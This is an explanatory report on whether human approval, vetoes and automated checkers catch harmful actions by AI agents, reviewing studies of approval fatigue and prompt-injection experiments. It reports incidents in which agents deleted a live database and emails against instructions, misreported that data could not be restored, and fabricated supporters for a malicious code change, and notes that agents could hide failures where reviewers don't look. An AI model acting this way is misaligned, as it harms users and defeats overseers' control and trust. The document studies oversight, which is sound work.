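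The agent could reduce the problem by asking the user what an ambiguous request means. Yang and colleagues recommend this, and Anthropic's February study described such questions as an important kind of oversight. But auto mode nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask.

How much the remaining misses matter depends on what the checker replaces. Anthropic describes a 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who had read every request carefully. In both its experiment with paid testers and its comparison of flagged sessions, the checker did better than people who click through prompts, and Anthropic uses that comparison to justify the default. But a weakness in the checker has a wider reach than one person's carelessness, because it is present in every session that relies on the same model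 and rules.

### People outside the arrangement

The checker mainly tests whether the user authorised an action. Someone who receives the agent's email, or whose files are on the same server, had no part in writing the limits and may never learn what they are.

Anthropic can also change the limits for everyone at once. In March, its default rules blocked an agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares. The current defaults allow this unless the content breaks another rule. If a company's website updates automatically from the main branch, code the agent sends there reaches the public.

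*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, raises a broader version of this concern. When agents from different organisations deal with each other, their interaction can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose a shop's agent reorders stock when a supplier's price falls, and the supplier's agent cuts the price whenever orders rise. A checker on each side could correctly find that every order and price cut was authorised while the warehouse fills up. The report distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open settings with no central authority. One company's checker is best suited to the first kind.

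Supporters of checkers can reply that human approval has the same defect, since the approver also works for the sender. Some of auto mode's default rules do protect other people. The agent may not delete shared resources it did not create, open a pull request in someone else's project unless the user named that project, or put personal details in a message without the user's authority. Outsiders can sometimes set their own limits too. The owner of a shared repository can block direct changes to the main branch, even if the sender's checker has approved them. The recipient of an email has no comparable control and depends on senders to keep messages to other people out of auto mode, as Evan Magnussen at Garner Health does.

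## The case that a human requirement gives false assurance

Supporters of approvals, vetoes and automated checkers disagree about when a person should step in, but they all expect that person to make a difference. Several critics doubt this, and think requiring a human can even do harm by making everyone else less careful about the machine. They give different reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. Some think people can't do the job, some think the job wears down people who could, and some think companies mention a human mainly to reassure customers.

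### Rules that assume people can spot the errors

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings, that call for people to oversee software in government decisions. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 assume officials can tell when the software is wrong, but that most research suggests they cannot.

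Some officials trust software too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong. Other officials make worse decisions by overruling the software. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected a program's advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Explaining the software's output to officials doesn't reliably help, because an explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

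Green also argues that these rules make bad software look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court had doubts about the program's errors and biases, but it relied on the judge's discretion to address them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it must not change any.

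Green would keep human oversight but make agencies justify the software before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the decision should involve software at all. It would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the software, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides whether city departments may use surveillance technology. Green thinks no amount of oversight is enough for some uses, such as facial recognition by the police.

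Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check at the time. Someone who approves an agent's actions often faces an easier question, such as whether the company owes this customer $40, and can look up the answer. Green also mentions a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors. So people's ability to oversee software seems to vary with the task. That weakens Green's general pessimism but strengthens the case for testing each arrangement before anyone relies on it. Private companies can run such tests too, even though they have no electorate to approve their plans.

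### Who takes the blame

After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the city's police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. A **moral crumple zone** is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so protects the technology's reputation.

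One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off backup pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

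The same could happen to someone who approves an agent's actions. Suppose a clerk has two hours to approve 600 invoice payments, or 12 seconds for each. The screen shows only the payee and the amount. Opening and reading an invoice takes 45 seconds, so the clerk can read at most 160 of them. One unread invoice is fake, and $9,000 goes to a fraudster. The log records the clerk's name beside the word "Approved", but not the manager who set the pace or the designer who left the invoice off the screen. The clerk did have a duty to approve payments and could have refused that one, but nobody could have checked the whole batch in two hours.

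Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that they had received no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The clerk is easier to blame than those technicians because the bad payment did appear on the screen.

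Elish mostly describes the problem, but suggests that regulators rethink how they certify automated systems. An autopilot can pass certification as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over in an emergency. If regulators certified the pilot and autopilot together, they would have to account for that weakness. In the clerk's case, a tester would examine the agent, the screen and the 12-second pace as one system. Green would also judge operators less harshly when nobody could reasonably have done what the job required.

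### Humanwashing

The clerk's employer could truthfully advertise that a person approves every payment. Wilson and colleagues call such language **humanwashing**, after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are. Humanwashing presents a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts, in this case the 12 seconds. Whether it is also false advertising is a separate legal question.

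They object to the loop metaphor partly because it hides such facts. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the clerk can see or whether a refusal would change anything. Companies can also benefit from this vagueness. European data-protection law restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company has a reason to mention a human but little reason to go into detail.

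Wilson and colleagues also challenge the assumption that adding a person must improve the result. They cite a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decisions but improved it on creative tasks. It also reduced performance when the AI was better than the people, and improved it when the AI wasn't.

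This finding is a warning about tasks that an agent already does better than its reviewer, because the reviewer may make the results worse. For other tasks, the comparison is demanding, because a person and an agent together can do worse than an expert working alone but still do better than the agent alone. If the agent would otherwise act unsupervised, the comparison with the agent alone is the one that matters. The review also compared overall performance, whereas a company may want an approver mainly to stop a rare disaster.

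Wilson and colleagues urge readers to ask what effect the human has on the decisions, or what effect the company claims, and whether anyone has evidence of it. They conclude that the claim is likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. The clerk's employer could start by counting how many payments the clerk refused or corrected. A count of zero would be suspicious, but all 600 payments might have been correct. To tell a careful clerk from a careless one, the employer would need to know which payments were bad.

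### Does using agents wear away the skill to oversee them?

Even a capable reviewer may lose that skill over time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, observed that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without practice, so an operator who has watched a machine for months may have little more skill than a beginner just when the job requires more than usual.

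Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also click "Approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Bainbridge finds it ironic that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator can at most judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should count. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is only partly true for AI agents, because the person checking may know something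 the agent doesn't. For example, a clerk who can't retrace every step of an agent's work may know that the company stopped using a supplier last week.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to notice mistakes. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants. Their first operators had learned by running them manually, but the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

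Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that a 1980s plant did not face. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which make the next review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

The evidence for skill loss comes mostly from outside the study of agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, an experiment in which people wrote essays with a language model, and research from 1995 on older automation. On agents, they cite work by Dhanorkar and co-authors on experienced software developers, who took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

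Such shortcuts are worrying, but the developers may have checked no more carefully before they had agents, so the shortcuts don't show that they lost a skill. To show that, researchers would have to test the same reviewers before and after months of using agents, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, but few of those interruptions seem to have been about preventing harm, so this finding doesn't show whether reviewers lose skill either.

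More direct research on agents has begun. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to warn that a small mistake by an agent can spread quickly through connected work, and they conclude that agents need more than a human in the loop. Samir Passi also co-wrote the study of developers and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three are not independent support for the argument. For now, skill loss among people who oversee agents is a plausible inference from other kinds of automation. It is most plausible for people who have stopped doing the underlying work themselves.

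Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job:

- **Interfaces.** Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a risky step.
- **Rotation and rest.** Employers could enforce breaks and move people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
- **Training.** Reviewers would regularly do the work without AI, and learn to notice when their own attention is slipping.
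- **Incentives.** Employers would stop rewarding reviewers for volume, and would not let people who benefit from an action approve it.

None of this can be done in 12 seconds, so the clerk's employer would first have to send fewer payments for review or hire more clerks. Users may also dislike software that makes them think harder, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

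Green is more doubtful that training will work, because studies have found that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Hollnagel and Dekker go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They apply Bainbridge's idea to the remedies, arguing that measures such as training and better design can make a problem worse. An employer can tell whether a change has helped only by measuring whether reviewers catch more errors afterward.

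### Is a weak check better than none?

Green rejects the general conclusion that companies should drop the human, although he thinks too much human involvement can make routine decisions worse when the software is well tested. Mitchell and colleagues want to give overseers more support rather than reduce their number. A check that misses most bad actions still stops some, so it does good unless it also changes what people let the agent do.

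A check that catches some bad payments can still increase losses if it leads the owner to put more money at risk. Suppose an agent makes 20 bad payments a month, averaging $200, because its owner doesn't trust it with larger sums. The loss is $4,000. A clerk who catches 30% of the bad payments cuts it to $2,800. But if the owner now feels safe enough to raise the limit, and the average bad payment grows to $1,000, the 14 that get past the clerk cost $14,000. A check that stops a share *c* of the losses leaves the owner better off than having no check and the old limit only if the amount at risk grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *c*). The owner breaks even when that amount grows by about 43% if the check stops 30% of the losses, or tenfold if it stops 90%.

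Defenders of human review can also reply that a flawed check has uses besides catching errors. It may deter an employee from using an agent to pay a friend's fake invoice, since a colleague might look. It's less clear that review would deter the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what a reviewer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

A human check also delays an action, which gives other people a chance to notice a mistake. Even an inattentive approver might have delayed the deletion of PocketOS's database by being away when the agent attempted it. But a clerk who clicks within 12 seconds adds almost no delay, and software can impose a longer one without a human, as Railway now does for deletions.

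The last reply is that approval makes someone responsible. Elish's cases show how that can go wrong, because a name in a log may only give investigators someone to blame. It is fair to hold the clerk responsible for a payment if the clerk had the invoice, time to read it and the authority to refuse. If the manager allowed only 12 seconds, the manager is mostly responsible.

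## Do people who must approve actions catch the harmful ones?

A clerk with a fake invoice on screen, enough time and the authority to refuse it may still approve it. Researchers can measure how often this happens by showing people a known bad action and counting how many stop it. Approvers did very badly in an experiment with more than a thousand people but much better in smaller ones, and the differences between the studies suggest what an approver needs to catch harmful actions.

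### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

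The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the checker alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
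| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the checker to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the checker alone would have stopped, and 76 points more than the person alone.

Two checks work best together when they miss different things, but the testers and the checker seem to miss some of the same commands, perhaps because those commands look more ordinary. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the checker caught, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116.

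This overlap accounts for only about ten commands, though. Without it, the pair would have stopped 953, or 90.5%, so the person adds little mainly because they block so few commands of any kind. A reviewer who caught half of what the checker missed would bring the total to 94.5%.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if a checker screened commands first, but the experiment did not test the two together. People might relax because software had already looked at the command, or read more closely because they received fewer requests. The calculation also leaves out needless refusals, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, although in its earlier test on staff's tool calls the checker needlessly blocked only 0.4%.

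### Tired, trusting or indifferent

Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This pattern fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless. Some of the drop could also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

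Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result. About five in six testers who saw a clearly dangerous command early in the session approved it. If all testers had blocked the command as often as this group did, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

One possible reason is automation bias, or too much trust in the agent. Another is habit, because testers who have clicked through thousands of prompts at work are already used to approving them. A third is indifference, because nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, which matters because the remedies differ. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who trusts the agent from the first prompt.

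The figure for real work could be higher or lower than 13.6%, because the test setting was artificial. People guarding their own company's database have more to lose than these testers did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands in the test were easier to recognise as dangerous than the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

The result also comes from the company that made the checker. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that he readily believed people click without reading when they are constantly asked to confirm actions. But he pointed out that the checker still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that it had largely dealt with hostile instructions planted in web pages and files.

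### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

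For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

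In the survey, though, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is accurate, an approver who waves through routine commands might still stop the rare dangerous one, and the case for requiring approval depends on this. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to stop dangerous commands. People probably overstate their own care, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may click approve to meet a deadline.

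In one comparison of harm in real use, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

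These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flag 100 manual sessions, 6 of them with serious harm, and 400 auto mode sessions, 10 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have a lower rate (2.5% versus 6%) but more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

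The users were not comparable either, because auto mode was still optional in those months and people who chose it may have had different habits and different work. "Manual" sessions could also include actions that no one saw, because users' advance approvals still applied. The comparison is decent evidence that manual approval, as people set it up, did not prevent serious harm, but it is weaker evidence about how people respond when asked to approve a harmful action.

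### Requests that hide their effects

Some approvers never had a fair chance. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or being open to doing so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not make the effect of the command clear. (A few reports involved both.)

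A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In another example, an agent asks to build a program, and a malicious component that the program depends on secretly reads the user's access keys. The agent uses an ordinary build command, so even a careful reader would approve it. Willison gives a similar case, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent that.

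Approval failed in two different ways in the 290 reports. Some users had stopped reviewing requests, while others reviewed requests that contained too little information. The first failure appeared in more than twice as many reports as the second. We can't use the reports to estimate how often approvers succeed, because a user who refuses a bad command has no damage to report.

In a small experiment, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the request matters by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In a typical harmful case, the user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the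 auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
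| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further benefit of moving from a complete log to a plain statement of the effect is less certain. After adjustment, approval of harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers with the log and those with the statement both approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

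With the better screens, people took about twice as long as with the bare prompt, reported more effort and refused slightly more harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, an approver could review 40 consequential tool calls in 22 minutes, but 400 calls of all kinds would take about three hours and forty minutes.

Even with the worst screen, the volunteers stopped 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The most obvious of several differences between the groups is how often they saw a harmful request. Someone who has just seen several bad requests expects another, while Anthropic's testers saw a single one among routine prompts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habit may become the main danger when bad requests are rare, as they normally are at work. Their percentages are best used to rank the screens, not to predict what share of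 harmful requests an office would catch.

They also tested the software that produces the statements, and it detected 89% of 120 prepared violations. An approver who relied on it would therefore sometimes read a statement that missed the problem. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a wrong statement. When the software could block actions on its own, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent. The researchers suggest leaving the clear cases to the software and sending people the cases where it lacks the evidence to decide. Anthropic's table supports this division, since a person adds nothing by reviewing what the checker has already caught.

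Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's actions once their effects are known. Their software lets the agent run its commands on a provisional copy of the user's files, then shows the user which files changed before making the changes permanent. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves, and in the other 3 the changes were still awaiting the user's review. The test doesn't show whether a user would have spotted them. The method also can't undo the leak of a password, so the software asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

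### Fewer requests

A reviewer who answers fewer requests can give each one more attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect. In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests, the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be certain to catch a dangerous action that came 25th, but would have a 60% chance if it came 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

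Turan tested this imaginary reviewer on 125 agent actions, mostly difficult ones, with an AI model scoring each for risk. When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 had to review every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions for review reduced that to 42%. When fewer actions were sent, the software allowed too many dangerous ones by itself, and when more were sent, the reviewer was too tired to catch them.

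An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. If the software sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer is not yet tired when the harmful action arrives.

No people took part in these tests. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that the assumption about fresh reviewers is far too optimistic. The testers in that experiment did get worse, as the model predicts, but they caught only 17% of dangerous commands at the start. If they are typical, sparing reviewers' attention would raise the share caught from about 5% to about 17%, a real gain that would still leave most dangerous commands approved.

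An experiment with people outside the software industry gives further reason for caution. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

Participants in one group approved or refused all 18 actions themselves and blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. For a second group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore brought no visible benefit, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody.

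The third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. The rules themselves allowed few of the rest. Participants had mostly chosen "ask me", which sent the decision back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Participants in this group were asked 56 times to approve something they had earlier said an assistant should never do, and they approved it 24 times. The experiment can't show why this group was more lenient. Participants in all three groups felt well in control.

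The first group's 59.6% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, though the two figures measure different things. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday effects, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, though some of those were arguably welcome. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem able to apply a preference, even if inconsistently, when they can see what an action does.

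### Whole plans

Asking users to approve a plan replaces many small requests with one large one. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read many of them but doesn't show whether they catch harmful steps. To test that, someone would have to plant harmful steps in plans and count how often users reject those plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

It also matters when the agent asks for approval. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the agents it reviewed worked from start to finish and left the user to inspect the final result. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, where they could correct an early mistake before the agent built on it. This is evidence of what people prefer, and they might also prefer an arrangement that catches fewer harmful actions.

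Approving a plan helps only if the agent's actions resemble it. One practitioner in the interviews gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. A person could have correctly approved that task without preventing the extra changes. Plan approval therefore suits decisions about the approach, while an email or a payment needs a second review once its actual content exists.

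### Does expertise help?

Airline pilots have more training in supervising automation than almost anyone who approves an agent's actions. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in which the automation needed their consent before acting. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the air traffic controller's instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly.

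The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, and they missed such errors most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the displays and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the system would do next. Both explanations apply readily to agents, whose unwanted extra actions also tend to accompany something the user did ask for.

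In an earlier survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation Management Strategies*, Olson and Sarter (2000) found that pilots strongly preferred automation that waits for consent, mostly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless stopped when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Time pressure made pilots worse at giving informed consent and less keen to be asked for it. A company that wants careful approvals in busy periods can't count on its staff to insist on them.

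General skill with software doesn't guarantee that people check actions carefully either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code would not reveal that the agent had read a password file while writing it.

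Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

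Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without checking them. These included destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports, and general carefulness may explain both behaviors. Still, the finding fits other evidence that approvers do better when they have something concrete to examine.

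### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's attempt at a harmful action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise. It had given them internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went outside the exercise and proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It invented several people who urged the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

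This maintainer had advantages that the testers in Anthropic's experiment lacked. The request was a complete proposal to change code the maintainer was responsible for, rather than one more command in a session. It came from a stranger, so the maintainer had no reason to trust the sender, and accepting it would not have helped the maintainer finish a task. The project also required approval before a change went in, so this one would have stayed out even if the maintainer had never answered.

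A single refusal can't establish a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted the same change. AISI was only partly reassured by the result. In several of the incidents it found, the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI's own staff were not approving the agent's actions and learned of the attempt from a security alert.

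### Which conditions help

The best-supported improvement is to show approvers what an action will do, along with the limits the user set. Knowing the particular code, customer or account seems to help approvers much more than general experience with automation does. Sending them fewer requests probably slows the decline in their attention during a long session, but it doesn't help them judge a request that nobody could understand. Asking people to approve whole plans is promising, but it hasn't yet been tested on plans known to be bad.

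For the retailer with 300 refunds, this suggests letting software settle the ordinary ones and sending the supervisor perhaps twenty doubtful cases, each with the order, the complaint and any earlier refund on one screen. Someone who handles that customer's account would be a better reviewer than whoever is free.

Even then, the supervisor will miss some harmful actions. With the most helpful screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 24% of the harmful requests, even though half of the requests they saw were harmful. A checker that misses 11% of dangerous actions, followed by a person who misses 24% of what remains, would let through less than 3% if their mistakes were unrelated. Anthropic's table suggests that the mistakes overlap, which would make the true figure higher. A payment or deletion that could ruin the company therefore needs some protection that doesn't depend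 on the checker or the person.

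## How a gate before external effect works and when it fails

Even a careful approver can't stop an action if the software doesn't wait for an answer. Some users try to make an agent wait by telling it to ask first. This failed in two well-known incidents because the agent didn't follow the instruction and could still act without approval.

### Telling the model to ask first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier conversation to fit what the model can read at once. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction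 during compaction and began deleting her email.

The user sent the agent three messages in about two minutes telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it. Her approval and her veto both depended on the model acting on what she wrote, so once it stopped doing so, she could not control it from her phone.

The evidence for this incident is Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent as having "reportedly tried" to delete the emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Yue calling the incident a "rookie mistake".

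The second incident is better confirmed, because the company admitted it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where an agent builds and runs apps. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, responded that it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also wrongly stated that restoring the data wouldn't work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually.

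Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to his post, reproduced by SFist (2025), Replit began separating the databases used for development from those used by live apps "to prevent this categorically". He did not propose a better-worded instruction. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags changes to the database's structure that could remove data, and applies them only after the user approves.

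Even if the agent forgets an instruction, it now can't access the live data. But it also writes the app's code, and the published app can change live records, so a bad line of code could still delete them after the user publishes it.

OpenClaw's software also has approval prompts, but its documentation lists them as off by default for commands on the host computer, in a setup called "YOLO". Yue's screenshot shows the agent running what look like such commands. A prompt would probably have held the first deletion for approval, whatever the model remembered. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a stricter option, a read-only session in which the agent doesn't have OpenClaw's file-editing tools.

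Instructions are still worth giving. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents that were given written limits stayed within them. But instructions only make harmful attempts less likely, and a gate is there to hold the ones that still happen.

### What a sound gate does

A gate works only if every route to the external effect passes through it. If an agent needs approval to use its email tool but can also send email by running a command, the approver controls only one of the two routes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies an old security principle called complete mediation, under which software checks each action when the agent attempts it, rather than checking the agent once at the start and trusting it from then on.

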